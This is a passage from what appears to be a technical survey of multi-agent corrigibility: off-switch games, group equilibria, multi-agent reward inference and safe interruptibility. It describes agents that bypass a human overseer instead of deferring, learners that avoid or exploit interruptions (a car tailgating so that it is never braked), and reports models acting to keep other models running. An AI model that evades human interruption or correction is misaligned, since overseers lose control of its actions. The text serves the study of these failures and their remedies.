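The paper does this calculation for only one agent. If both agents believe that each action is worth 0.4 on average, the same calculation applies to both, and both acting is an equilibrium even though their beliefs are identical. The table below applies the paper's payoff formulas to three sizes of bonus. The resulting numbers do not appear in the paper.

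| Bonus c | Both wait | One acts, one waits | Both act | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.869 | 0.835 | 0.800 | both wait |
| 0.11 | 0.916 | 0.907 | 0.910 | both wait, or both act |
| 0.15 | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.950 | both act |

With a bonus of 0.15, an agent whose partner waits gains less than 0.001 by acting, so it is not quite an equilibrium for both agents to wait.

Unlike the advertising agents, these agents have the same payoff and the same beliefs, so the pair of choices they value most is always an equilibrium. With a bonus of 0.15, that pair is for both to act. They bypass the human because they expect her mistakes to do more harm than her oversight would prevent, much as a single confident agent would. If their shared belief is sound, she is better off on average. With a bonus of 0.11, they might both act even though they would do slightly better if both waited, like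 the piano carriers who both choose the back door.

In the advertising example, by contrast, each agent expects to lose substantially from the equilibrium they reach. The failure therefore does not require disagreement, but disagreement can produce a result that neither agent wants and neither can avoid by changing only its own choice.

### How common the failure is

The paper's theorem establishes only that failures exist for some composition functions and beliefs. In these cases, each agent is individually corrigible, but both waiting is not the only equilibrium. In a footnote, however, Agrawal and colleagues call such failures "the norm" and report checking a range of composition functions, including weighted sums, the larger or smaller of the two utilities, and linear functions that give more or less than the sum.

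The paper leaves its supporting plots to an extended version. Agrawal's list of publications did not include one as of March 2026, and the earlier workshop version does not contain the plots either. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) cites the paper to support the claim that safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups, but he offers no further evidence about the game. Anderson works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, as does Hammond, one of the paper's three authors.

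The marginal contribution principle can be used to check part of the claim without the plots. Suppose the combined utility is the larger of the two agents' utilities, as when two agents can each reply to a complaint on a firm's website and readers judge the firm by the better reply. If agent 2 posts, a reply from agent 1 can improve the result but cannot make it worse. Agent 1's marginal contribution is therefore never negative, so it gains nothing by asking a human who might stop it. The same is true of agent 2, so both acting is an equilibrium for any beliefs, as long as the human sometimes errs.

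This equilibrium can be very bad. Suppose both agents believe that each reply is worth −3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the human is highly reliable, with β = 0.1. The threshold for an agent working alone is 5, so it would wait. If both agents wait, the human will almost always stop both replies, and the result is worth about 0. If both post, the better reply is worth about −2.4 on average. Yet neither agent gains by waiting alone, because the other's reply has already done the harm and posting a second reply can only help. Both waiting is also an equilibrium, so agents that could coordinate would choose it.

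For this composition function, the claim holds however the agents' beliefs vary. The claim is much weaker for the constant bonus. With a bonus of 0.15, only agents with a mean between 0.35 and 0.5 switch from waiting to acting when the other agent acts. That is 15% of the range in which they are individually corrigible. A smaller bonus affects proportionally fewer agents. Almost any departure from additivity may cause a failure for some beliefs, but that does not make failures likely in a typical pair of agents. Nobody has measured how the effects of real agents' actions combine or how the agents' beliefs about them are distributed.

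A composition function can also make an agent more willing to wait. If acting together carries a penalty of 0.15 instead of a bonus, an agent with a mean of 0.6 would act alone but wait if the other agent acts, because its marginal contribution then has a mean of 0.45. Penalties like this arise when agents compete for the same limited supply.

The paper excludes actions that have value only in combination. Its own principle suggests that these actions can cause a new failure, although Agrawal and colleagues say they cannot and leave the proof to the extended version. Suppose a safe opens only if two agents each turn a key, and opening it is worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 1. An agent working alone gets 0 from all three choices, so it is individually corrigible by definition. If the other agent turns its key, the first agent's marginal contribution has a mean of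 1, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so it turns its key too, and both acting is an equilibrium. The unpublished proof may use a narrower meaning of individual corrigibility, but the paper's definition does not rule this case out.

### Assumptions that affect the result

Only the additive theorem covers more than two agents. With other composition functions, it is unclear whether larger groups fail more often or coordinate more easily. Larger groups are a particular problem for the softmax model of the human, because she chooses among outcomes, and ten waiting agents give her 1,024 of them. The model also counts equivalent outcomes separately. Suppose opening the safe is worth 2 and β is 1. If one agent has already turned its key and the other is waiting, the human has two outcomes to choose from and opens the safe 88% of the time. If both are waiting, three of her four outcomes leave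 it closed, and she opens it only 71% of the time. A real person would probably see the same question in both cases, whether to open the safe. Some of the agents' incentive to act in the model may come from this feature of the softmax rule.

The agents' beliefs are also fixed, although each knows exactly what the other believes. In the advertising example, agent 1 knows that agent 2 values campaign 2 at 0.48 on average, but still values it at −0.48. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesian agents with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree in this way, so the advertising agents must have started from different priors or failed to learn from each other. If each gave equal weight to both estimates, they would value both campaigns at 0. Their marginal contributions would then also have a mean of 0, so neither would act just because the other did.

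The game does not let the agents communicate or take turns either. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that an agent that moves first might credibly show that it is willing to wait. The advertising table indicates that this depends on which agent goes first:

- **Agent 1 goes first.** If it visibly commits to waiting, agent 2 prefers to wait as well, for 0.40 instead of 0.39. Agent 1 gets 0.39, which is more than it would get by acting or switching off first. Both agents wait.
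- **Agent 2 goes first.** If it commits to waiting, agent 1 prefers to act and agent 2 gets only 0.03. Agent 2 therefore acts, which is worth 0.10, and agent 1 responds by acting too.

A promise would not be enough when the agents choose at the same time, because agent 1 would gain by breaking it. Agrawal and colleagues warn that agents may also misrepresent what they intend, and Garber and colleagues showed that an additional message can make even a single agent defer less.

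Other assumptions simplify the agents' motives. Both agents know that they have the same payoff, whereas real agents may be unsure whether their interests conflict. The modeled agents' payoffs also give them no reason to care whether another agent keeps running. However, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, found that language models sometimes act to keep other models running without being told to.

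### Possible remedies

Agrawal and colleagues propose three approaches but do not develop any of them in detail.

One option is to design systems so that the effects of the agents' actions approximately add up. If the firm gave each campaign its own fixed budget, the utilities would be additive, and both waiting would be the only pure equilibrium even though the agents still disagreed. But the firm could no longer move money from one campaign to the other. How close to additive the effects must be depends on the agents. With σ = β = 1, an agent with a mean of 0.48 will act in response to the other if the bonus for acting together is more than 0.02, while an agent with a mean of 0.1 will wait unless the bonus is more than 0.4.

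They also suggest rewards that make each agent account for how its actions affect the others' results. This could help agents with separate payoffs, such as the two nations' cyber defence systems. It is harder to see how it would help the advertising agents, because their payoff already includes the whole effect on the firm, and they act because they disagree about what that effect is.

The third approach is to reward agents directly for waiting. In the advertising example, the most that either agent can gain by refusing to wait is less than 0.09, which is agent 1's gain from acting when agent 2 acts. A reward of 0.1 would therefore make waiting the best choice for each agent, whatever the other did. Designers would need some idea of the stakes to choose the amount, since multiplying all the utilities and β by ten would also multiply the required reward by ten. A very large reward would avoid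 this difficulty, but as with Nayebi's deference component, the agents would then ask the human even when her time was worth more than her answer.

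## Agents unsure whether their interests conflict

The two advertising agents know that they have the same payoff, but they disagree about how large it will be. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies almost the reverse case, in which two agents have the same beliefs but may have different payoffs. It was the only earlier work on corrigibility with several agents that Agrawal and colleagues knew of.

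### Asking a human who follows a fixed rule

Each agent can take action A, take action B, or ask the human, who then picks A or B for it. No agent can switch itself off, but B can stand for doing nothing. With only one agent and B worth 0, this is the original off-switch game.

The human does not plan ahead. Each agent believes that she picks the option that is best for it with probability p, and otherwise picks the worst. Unlike the softmax human, she is as likely to err on an important choice as on a trivial one. Dable-Heath and colleagues argue that a real person is unlikely to understand an AI system's model of the world, and will simply choose from the options she is given. The human has a larger role in some other models. She decides whether to oversee the agent in Overman and Bayati's game, and she first sends it messages in Benavoli and colleagues' game.

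The agents are also unsure which of two games they are playing. They average the payoffs over both games and over the human's possible errors, which produces a single table with three choices for each agent. The researchers then look for the Nash equilibria of that table.

They call the system corrigible if the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to ask. This is stricter than group corrigibility, which ignores mixed equilibria and allows more than one pure equilibrium. For example, suppose two agents are certain that their actions are good, the effects add up, and the human never errs. Acting and asking are then equally good, so every combination of the two is an equilibrium. The pair is group corrigible but fails the stricter test.

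### When each agent has one best action

In the first example, two industrial robots each process resource A or resource B, and they are unsure which of two sets of preferences the human has. Both robots receive the payoff shown.

| Robot 1, robot 2 | First preferences | Second preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3 | 3 |
| A, B | 4 | 1 |
| B, A | 1 | 4 |
| B, B | 2 | 2 |

Under the first preferences, robot 1 should choose A and robot 2 should choose B, whatever the other does. Under the second, the reverse is true. Dable-Heath and colleagues call such games monotone.

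A phase diagram shows the equilibria, computed with Gambit, a program for solving games. Its axes are the probability of the first preferences and p. The robots ask more as p rises, and they are corrigible in a region of the diagram.

The thresholds below, which mark where this region begins, follow from the paper's payoff formulas but do not appear in the paper. Suppose the two sets of preferences are equally likely and robot 2 chooses A. If robot 1 also chooses A, it gets 3. If it asks, it gets 3.5 on average when the human is right and 2 when she is wrong, so it should ask if p, the probability that she is right, is above 2/3. The threshold is the same if robot 2 chooses B or asks.

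| Probability of the first preferences | Robot 1 asks if p is above | Robot 2 asks if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.97 | 0.90 |

As the robots become more certain of the preferences, they need a more reliable human before they will both ask.

These thresholds depend on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Dable-Heath and colleagues use the numbers 1 to 4 to rank the outcomes, and claim in their appendix that only the ranking affects the equilibrium. But suppose the best outcome is worth 10 instead of 4, with the two sets of preferences equally likely and p at 0.7. Both robots asking is still an equilibrium, worth 7.3. Robot 1 choosing B and robot 2 choosing A is now also an equilibrium, worth 5.5, because either robot would get less by asking alone. The system is therefore no longer corrigible, even though the ranking is the same.

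### When the other possibility is a conflict

In the second example, the agents are unsure whether they have the same interests.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | No conflict: both get | Conflict: agent 1 gets | Conflict: agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| A, B | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B, A | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B, B | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If there is no conflict, A is always better for both. In the conflict game, agent 1 wants their choices to differ and agent 2 wants them to match. From any outcome, one of them would gain by switching, and these switches form a cycle. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this a harmonic game, a term that Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) introduced in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*. Harmonic games generically have no pure equilibrium, whereas games with a common payoff always have at least one.

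The phase diagram for this example shows a single equilibrium, possibly mixed, at each point. When the agents are nearly certain that they have no conflict, they choose A without asking. One region is again corrigible, but in another an agent asks more often as the human becomes *less* rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this counterintuitive and hard to predict, and they report it as a computed result without deriving it.

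Their formulas can be used to derive how the agents behave in equilibrium when they are certain that they are in conflict and p is between 1/2 and 1. Agent 1 asks with probability p and otherwise chooses A, while agent 2 asks with probability 2 − 2p and otherwise chooses B.

| p | Agent 1 asks | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% of the time | 80% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 20% |

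Agent 2 asks less as the human improves because, in a mixed equilibrium, its rate of asking must make agent 1's two options equally good. Otherwise agent 1 would not randomise. At p = 0.75, agent 1 loses 0.5 by asking instead of choosing A if agent 2 chooses B, and gains 0.5 if agent 2 asks, so the options are equally good when agent 2 asks half the time. At p = 0.9, agent 1 loses only 0.2 in the first case and gains 0.8 in the second. If agent 2 still asked half the time, agent 1 would always ask, and agent 2 would then do better by always choosing B. Agent 1's options are equally good again only when agent 2 asks 20% of the time.

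A small chance that the agents' interests agree is enough to create a corrigible region. If that chance is r, both agents asking is the only equilibrium when p is above both 1 − r and (1 + r)/2. With r at 10%, agent 2 asks 89% of the time at p = 0.6 and 56% at p = 0.75, but both agents always ask once p is above 0.9. The threshold is lowest, at p = 2/3, when r is 1/3. In these calculations, only agent 2 asks less as the supervisor becomes more rational, and only over part of the range, so Dable-Heath and colleagues are too broad when they write in their discussion that the agents ask less.

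The conflict payoffs are also inconsistent. The two agents' payoffs add up to 5 in every outcome, yet if both ask and the human is right, the formulas give each of them 4, which no choice of hers could produce. In a consistent version, if only one agent asks, she might help it at the other's expense, and if both ask, she might be equally likely to side with either. If the agents are certain that their interests conflict, agent 2 then asks 89% of the time at p = 0.6 and 75% at p = 0.7, and above 0.75 both agents always ask. The odd effect still occurs after this correction, but the size and position of the regions depend on an assumption that the paper does not justify.

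### A defender and an adversary

Dable-Heath and colleagues also model an AI system that defends a computer network against an attacker. The defender may have access to critical infrastructure and might disrupt it to remove an intruder, so the owners want the defender to ask first.

The defender and the adversary each choose A or B, but only the defender can ask the human for advice. The human knows which game they are playing and sees the adversary's move before she advises the defender. She recommends the better action for the defender with probability p, and the worse one otherwise. The adversary also knows which game it is, but it does not know about the human or what the defender believes.

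If the adversary plays A, the defender gets a from action A and c from action B. If the adversary plays B, it gets b from action A and d from action B. Let q be the probability, averaged over the defender's belief about the games, that the adversary plays A. Two quantities are then enough to state the theorem:

G = q × E[max(a − c, 0)] + (1 − q) × E[max(b − d, 0)]

L = q × E[max(c − a, 0)] + (1 − q) × E[max(d − b, 0)].

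G is the average amount by which A beats B, counting cases where B is better as zero, and L is the same for B over A. The defender has an incentive to ask if both of these inequalities hold:

- p × L > (1 − p) × G, which makes asking better than A
- p × G > (1 − p) × L, which makes asking better than B.

The first condition has the same form as the one Wängberg and colleagues found for a single agent, with the human equally reliable in both cases. The second swaps A and B. Together they require p to be greater than max(G, L)/(G + L).

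Suppose, as an invented example, that the defender knows the adversary's move and believes A is better than B by 2 with probability 0.7 and worse by 2 with probability 0.3. Then G is 1.4 and L is 0.6, so the defender asks only if p is above 1.4/2 = 0.7. If B is worth 0, A is worth 0.8 on average and asking is worth 2p − 0.6, which is 1 at p = 0.8 and 0.6 at p = 0.6. As in the single-agent game with equal stakes, the human has to be right more often than the defender's own best guess. If A could be worse by 4 instead of 2, L would be 1.2 and the threshold would fall to about 0.54.

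The paper draws three corollaries. (Its appendix describes p as the probability of a wrong choice, but the formulas there treat it as the probability of a right one.)

When the human is always right (p = 1), the defender has a reason to ask only if it is unsure which action is better. Dable-Heath and colleagues conclude that any uncertainty about the payoffs in each pair, (a, c) and (b, d), is enough, which is too strong. A defender that knows A is worth either 5 or 9 and B is worth 2 gains nothing by asking, because A is better either way. A defender that knows every payoff may still gain by asking if the best action depends on the adversary's move, since the human can see that move.

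At p = 1/2, she chooses at random. The two inequalities become L > G and G > L, which cannot both hold, so asking is at best as good as acting.

At p = 0, she always picks the worse action. Neither inequality can hold, so the defender never has a reason to ask.

The theorem can be unreliable when the adversary knows which game is being played, because it averages the payoffs and the adversary's moves separately, while such an adversary chooses its move to suit the payoffs. Suppose two games are equally likely. In the first, both sides get 2 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise, and the adversary plays A. In the second, both get 2 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise, and the adversary plays B. Each of these moves is part of an equilibrium. Action A earns the defender 2 in both games, so the defender should choose A without asking, unless the human is perfect, when asking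 is equally good. But the separate averages make A and B look equally good, so the theorem wrongly implies that the defender has an incentive to ask whenever p is above 1/2. This error does not arise if the adversary's moves do not depend on the game, as with an attacker that repeats a fixed routine.

For several pairs of games, Dable-Heath and colleagues plotted the region in which the defender asks the human. Its shape varies greatly between pairs. They then averaged over all pairs of symmetric two-action games, assuming the adversary plays an equilibrium strategy. On average, the defender asks more when it is less sure which game it is playing and when the human is more reliable, and the region's boundary is almost straight.

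Symmetric games are an odd choice for modelling an attack, because attackers and defenders of real networks usually want opposite things. In a symmetric game, the two sides receive equal payoffs if both choose A or both choose B, so they agree about which of these two outcomes is better. In one of the plotted games, "no conflict", they even have the same favourite outcome.

### Strategic players and larger games

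A human who follows a fixed rule cannot learn anything from being asked. In the conflict game, a human who could learn might notice that agent 2 asks only some of the time and take this into account. She might also refuse to help an agent whose interests conflict with her own. An adversary that knew about her could change its moves because she would see them, or try to mislead her. The defender's estimate of those moves would then be wrong.

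Asking also carries no penalty in either game. Dable-Heath and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that asks before every action is no longer autonomous, and leave open how to make it ask only when the decision is critical. They treat the agents' beliefs as fixed, and only suggest ways to study agents that adapt over time.

Larger games are harder to analyse. If the defender has n actions, including asking, the theorem needs up to n − 1 inequalities, and each gains terms with more adversaries. Designers must also work out what the adversaries will do. Dable-Heath and colleagues used only a sample of the games with three actions. They expect defenders to ask less often in larger games, because an unreliable human's choice gives the defender less information.

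The definition of corrigibility also becomes harder to check. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, prove that determining whether a game has more than one Nash equilibrium is NP-hard, even with two players in symmetric positions. This could be a problem when each agent has hundreds of choices, though not when each has three. Group corrigibility is easier to check for two agents because it involves only pure equilibria, which a program can find by checking every combination of choices.

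## Several agents that learn at the same time

In the games of Agrawal and colleagues and of Dable-Heath and colleagues, the agents' beliefs never change. Real agents may learn while they work, and if several learn at once, each one's behaviour influences what the others learn. This affects both how well they can work out what a human wants and what they learn when a human interrupts one of them.

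### Sharing what the agents see

Suppose several robots serve Ann, and none of them knows what she wants. If they share everything they observe and follow a joint plan, they are in effect one agent with more actions. Two robots with four actions each have 16 joint actions, and ten robots have about a million. The reduction for assistance games still applies, because Ann's objective is the only private information.

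Robots that all see the same things do not need to exchange messages, since each can work out the same belief and joint plan. If several plans are equally good, the robots still have to settle on one, a problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave to future work.

The problem is much harder if each robot sees things that the others do not. Each robot's best action then depends on what the others have probably seen and on what they think it has seen. This is the general team problem, or decentralised POMDP, that the assistance-game reduction avoids. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that it is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. This is widely believed but unproven for NP-hard problems.

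The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories. If a robot receives one of two private signals at each step, there are 1,024 sequences it could have seen after ten steps. A complete plan has to specify an action for each of the 2,046 possible sequences of one to ten signals. With two available actions, a single robot has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible plans, a number with 616 digits. A coordinator planning for the whole team would have to track every robot's history, whereas in the original assistance game it only has to track the state and θ.

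### One action, two interpretations

Robots that do not share what they know can also draw opposite conclusions from the same action. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a human who walks through a maze to a target while an agent decides which doors to unlock. Her route depends on which doors are open, so the agent must know the layout to interpret her route.

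The same thing can happen with two robots in a kitchen. In this invented example, Ann's coffee is normally in the left cupboard and her tea in the right one. This morning robot 1 swapped them. Ann saw the swap, but robot 2 did not. Both robots think that she is equally likely to want either drink and that she opens the wrong cupboard 20% of the time. When she opens the left cupboard, robot 1 becomes 80% sure that she wants tea, and robot 2 becomes 80% sure that she wants coffee.

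Robot 1 now takes out a teapot or a coffee pot, while robot 2 fetches tea leaves or ground coffee. As before, the right drink is worth 10 to Ann, the wrong one −5 and no drink 0. If the robots shared what they knew, they would make tea, which is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 on average. Instead, robot 1 takes out the teapot, robot 2 fetches ground coffee, and Ann gets no drink.

Robot 2 can do better if it knows that robot 1 sometimes swaps the drinks, but it then has to reason about what robot 1 knows. Suppose robot 2 puts the chance of a swap at 30%, and robot 1 can predict what robot 2 will fetch.

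- If robot 2 fetches coffee, the robots make coffee when there was no swap, which is worth 7. When there was a swap, robot 1 knows that coffee is probably wrong and takes out the teapot, so Ann gets no drink. The average is 0.7 × 7 = 4.9.
- If robot 2 fetches tea, the robots make a drink only when there was a swap, and the average is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1.

Robot 2 should therefore fetch coffee. The result is still 2.1 worse than if robot 1 had mentioned the swap.

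An agent can also change the situation to learn more. In experiments by Kleine Büning and colleagues, an agent that chose mazes to test the human's responses estimated her objective much better than one that watched her in a fixed maze. With two learning agents, however, each one's experiments change the human behaviour that the other observes. If the agents do not tell each other about their experiments, they may make the same mistake about her as robot 2.

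### Learning from people who respond to each other

The people an agent watches may also be responding to one another. In multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, the agent tries to infer each person's rewards from how the group behaves together.

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) uses the stag hunt to show that a single observed equilibrium reveals very little about the agents' payoffs. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and an observer sees both hunt stag. The observer can conclude that neither hunter would gain by being the only one to switch to hare, but the other payoffs could be anything. All three games below fit what the observer saw.

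| Hunter 1, hunter 2 | True payoffs | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| **Pure equilibria** | both stag, or both hare | both stag | every outcome except both hare |

Hunters who make softmax errors reveal more, because how often they choose each option shows how much they prefer it. With the true payoffs, a hunter with β = 2 chooses stag about 78% of the time, and a hunter with β = 1 about 89%. If the observer knows both values of β and that the payoffs are symmetric, it can work out from these frequencies that stag is worth 3 more than hare to a hunter whose partner hunts stag, and 1 less if the partner hunts hare.

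Those differences don't show how each hunter wants the other to behave. Suppose each hunter also gained 9 whenever the other hunted hare. Neither hunter's own choice affects this bonus, so both would behave as before. But each would now get 10 if both hunted hare, and still only 3 if both hunted stag. An agent that wanted to help would need to steer them towards stag without the bonus and towards hare with it, but it could not learn from their behaviour whether the bonus existed.

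Freihaut and Ramponi find that an observer can in general recover only the average reward of each action, weighted by how often the other player makes each choice. But if the game is zero-sum and the reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action, the observer can recover the reward itself up to a constant.

Other results apply when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives rank conditions for recovering the weights in zero-sum games with softmax players. The players' behaviour must supply at least as many independent equations as there are unknown weights. Otherwise, the method returns a set of possible rewards. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also estimates how rational the players are. This requires fixing the overall size of the weights, because doubling both the weights and β leaves behaviour unchanged. The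 players must also not choose at random, because random choices provide no information about what they want.

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that estimating the whole set of possible payoffs is impossible in general if the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium. This is because no finite record can show whether a player never uses an action or uses it very rarely. An action they never use may be much worse than the one they do use, but if they use it even once in a million rounds, the two must be exactly equally good.

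The task becomes possible if the observer knows a minimum frequency for every action the players use. If the minimum is one in 1,000, the observer needs about 3,000 rounds to be 95% sure of seeing a given used action at least once. Once the observer knows which actions are in use, halving the error in the estimated payoffs takes about four times as many observations.

Because of these limits, *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for studying recorded social behaviour, aims only to find rewards that make the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives. These may not be the true rewards.

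### Learning more by changing one's own behaviour

An agent that takes part in the game can get around some of these limits. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader that commits to a policy and a softmax follower that responds to it. Its main application is a ranger patrol that must work out what poachers want.

Suppose a poacher values the north of a park v more than the south, and loses c if he is caught. The patrol spends 75% of its time in the north and 25% in the south, and catches him if they are in the same place. Going north is then worth v − 0.5c more to him than going south. If he chooses each side equally often, the patrol learns only that v = 0.5c. For example, v could be 1 and c could be 2, or v could be 5 and c could be 10. Watching him for longer under the same schedule will not distinguish these cases. But if the patrol divides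 its time equally, the risk is the same on both sides, and the patrol can infer v from his choices.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games this problem arises whichever single policy the leader uses. No amount of data then guarantees that the leader will learn rewards good enough to choose a nearly optimal policy. Their algorithm instead has the leader use a series of policies, chosen to reveal more about the follower. After K interactions, the loss from relying on the learned rewards is roughly proportional to 1/√K, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

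The algorithm assumes that the follower responds to each policy as if it were the only one. A poacher who knew that the patrol was experimenting might mislead it. The model also assumes that only the leader learns. If two patrols with different employers were experimenting in the same park, each would have to know the other's schedule to interpret what the poacher did.

### Safe interruptibility for one learner

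Agents that learn by trial and error can also learn from human interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of the task, carrying boxes is worth only 0.5 on average, and it learns to stay inside.

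Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with three components:

- a rule I that says when to interrupt the agent
- a probability θₜ that the agent obeys an interruption at step t (this θ is unrelated to the human's objective in an assistance game)
- a policy that the agent follows while interrupted, such as standing still.

An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any such rule and interruption policy, some sequence of θₜ rises towards 1 and still lets the agent learn the behaviour that is optimal in the task without interruptions. The agent has to ignore some interruptions while it learns, because otherwise people might prevent it from ever trying certain actions.

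Q-learning meets this definition if the agent explores enough, but SARSA, another common method, does not. SARSA updates its estimates using the value of the action the agent takes next, which a human may have forced on it, while Q-learning uses the value of the best next action.

For example, suppose an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or take a route that earns 1 per step. At one point on the route, people interrupt the agent at least half the time, and when they do, it earns 0 for that step. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The route is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 with them. A Q-learning agent values the route at 2 and takes it. A SARSA agent includes the interruptions in its estimate, so it learns to stay where nobody will interrupt it.

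Orseau and Armstrong correct SARSA by having the agent update its estimate using an action drawn from the policy it would have followed without the interruption. They also prove that a slightly weaker form of safe interruptibility can be achieved for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

### Two cars on a narrow road

These results do not carry over to several learners. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam is in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car earns rewards for going fast and loses a little if it gets too close to the car in front.

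Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Suppose a fast step is worth 10, a slow step is worth 4, and following too closely loses 1. If Bob's car keeps its distance and Adam brakes 30% of the time, it earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 per step. If it follows too closely, Adam never brakes and it earns 10 − 1 = 9. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't do so safely.

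Using a safely interruptible algorithm in each car does not prevent this. Bob never interrupts his own car, so its algorithm has no interruptions to correct for and treats Adam's braking as ordinary traffic. A malicious person in Adam's seat could brake in a pattern that teaches Bob's car to drive dangerously.

### A definition for several learners

The 2016 definition requires the agent to learn an optimal policy. With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and many learning methods have no guarantee of ever settling down. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by how the agents learn instead of by what they finally do. It has two conditions:

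1. **Enough exploration.** The probability of obeying interruptions can rise towards 1 while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
2. **Updates that do not depend on interruptions.** Given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new estimate is the same however likely interruptions are.

The definition still allows interruptions to influence the outcome. Interruptions can make the agents visit some states more often, so if there are several equilibria, they may determine which one the agents reach.

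Exploration is harder with more agents. In the worst case, people try to interrupt every agent at every step, and some combinations of actions may occur only if all m agents ignore the interruption and explore at the same time. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose that, after n visits to a state, each agent should explore with a probability proportional to 1 divided by the m-th root of n, and ignore interruptions at a similar rate. The probability of such a combination then falls as 1/n². The sum of these probabilities over all visits is finite, so the agents may eventually stop trying that combination, and the proof fails.

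Using the 2m-th root instead corrects this. The chance then falls as 1/n, so the sum grows without limit. With one agent, the 2m-th root is the square root that Orseau and Armstrong use. The table shows what this correction implies if the constant of proportionality is 1.

| Agents | Interruptions each agent ignores after 10,000 visits | Visits until each ignores only 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
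| 2 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 63% | 10²⁰ |

Designers could choose a smaller constant so that the agents obey more often from the start, but exploration would take longer. El Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that a schedule based on 1/log(t) works, where t is the total number of steps. Each agent then ignores about 11% of interruptions after 10,000 steps and 7% after a million, regardless of the number of agents. The researchers expect faster schedules to work in practice, since people will rarely try to interrupt every agent all the time.

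### What each agent can observe

Whether the second condition holds depends on what the agents can see. *Joint action learners* see what every agent does and estimate a value for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that these learners meet the definition if they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule. A rule is neutral if, given the agents' actions, interruptions affect neither the update formula nor the data it uses. Q-learning is neutral, but standard SARSA is not, because its data include the next action, which an interruption may have forced.

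The proof works because the result of a combination of actions does not depend on why the agents chose those actions. If Bob's car observes that Adam's car braked, it records the slow step under "Adam's car brakes" and does not change its estimate for keeping its distance while Adam's car drives on.

Bob's car still has to predict what Adam's car will do. If it bases this prediction on past behaviour, it will again learn that Adam brakes less when it is close. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this and say the definition would have to cover every quantity the agents use to choose their actions. Joint learning also needs a lot of data. For example, ten agents with four actions each have more than a million combinations of actions to evaluate in every state.

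*Independent learners* avoid this by estimating values only for their own actions, but even with Q-learning they do not meet the definition. In the paper's counterexample, agents a and b each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force a to choose 0 and b to choose 1.

Suppose b currently prefers 1 but explores by picking at random 20% of the time. Without interruptions, b chooses 0 in 10% of rounds, so when a chooses 0, it earns 1 in 10% of rounds. If b obeys interruptions 90% of the time, this falls to 1%. Agent a can't see what b did, so it learns a lower value for 0 than it would without interruptions.

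### Discarding interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a fix for independent learners. After each step, every agent receives a signal that shows whether any agent was interrupted, and all agents discard the interrupted steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, with this change, independent learners meet the definition if they have a neutral rule and explore enough. In the road example, Bob's car would ignore every step in which Adam took control.

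Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted experience can bias what an agent learns. Suppose a turn leads onto ice 20% of the time, and the car's software marks a step as interrupted whenever the car reaches ice. If the car discards those steps, it will learn that the turn never leads onto ice. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the decision to interrupt depends on the situation before the agents act, not on the result.

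The repair has practical drawbacks. Adam's car has to report every interruption to Bob's car, even if different companies built them. The repair can also waste a lot of data. If people try to interrupt two agents at every step and each obeys 90% of the time, only 1% of the steps remain as usable data.

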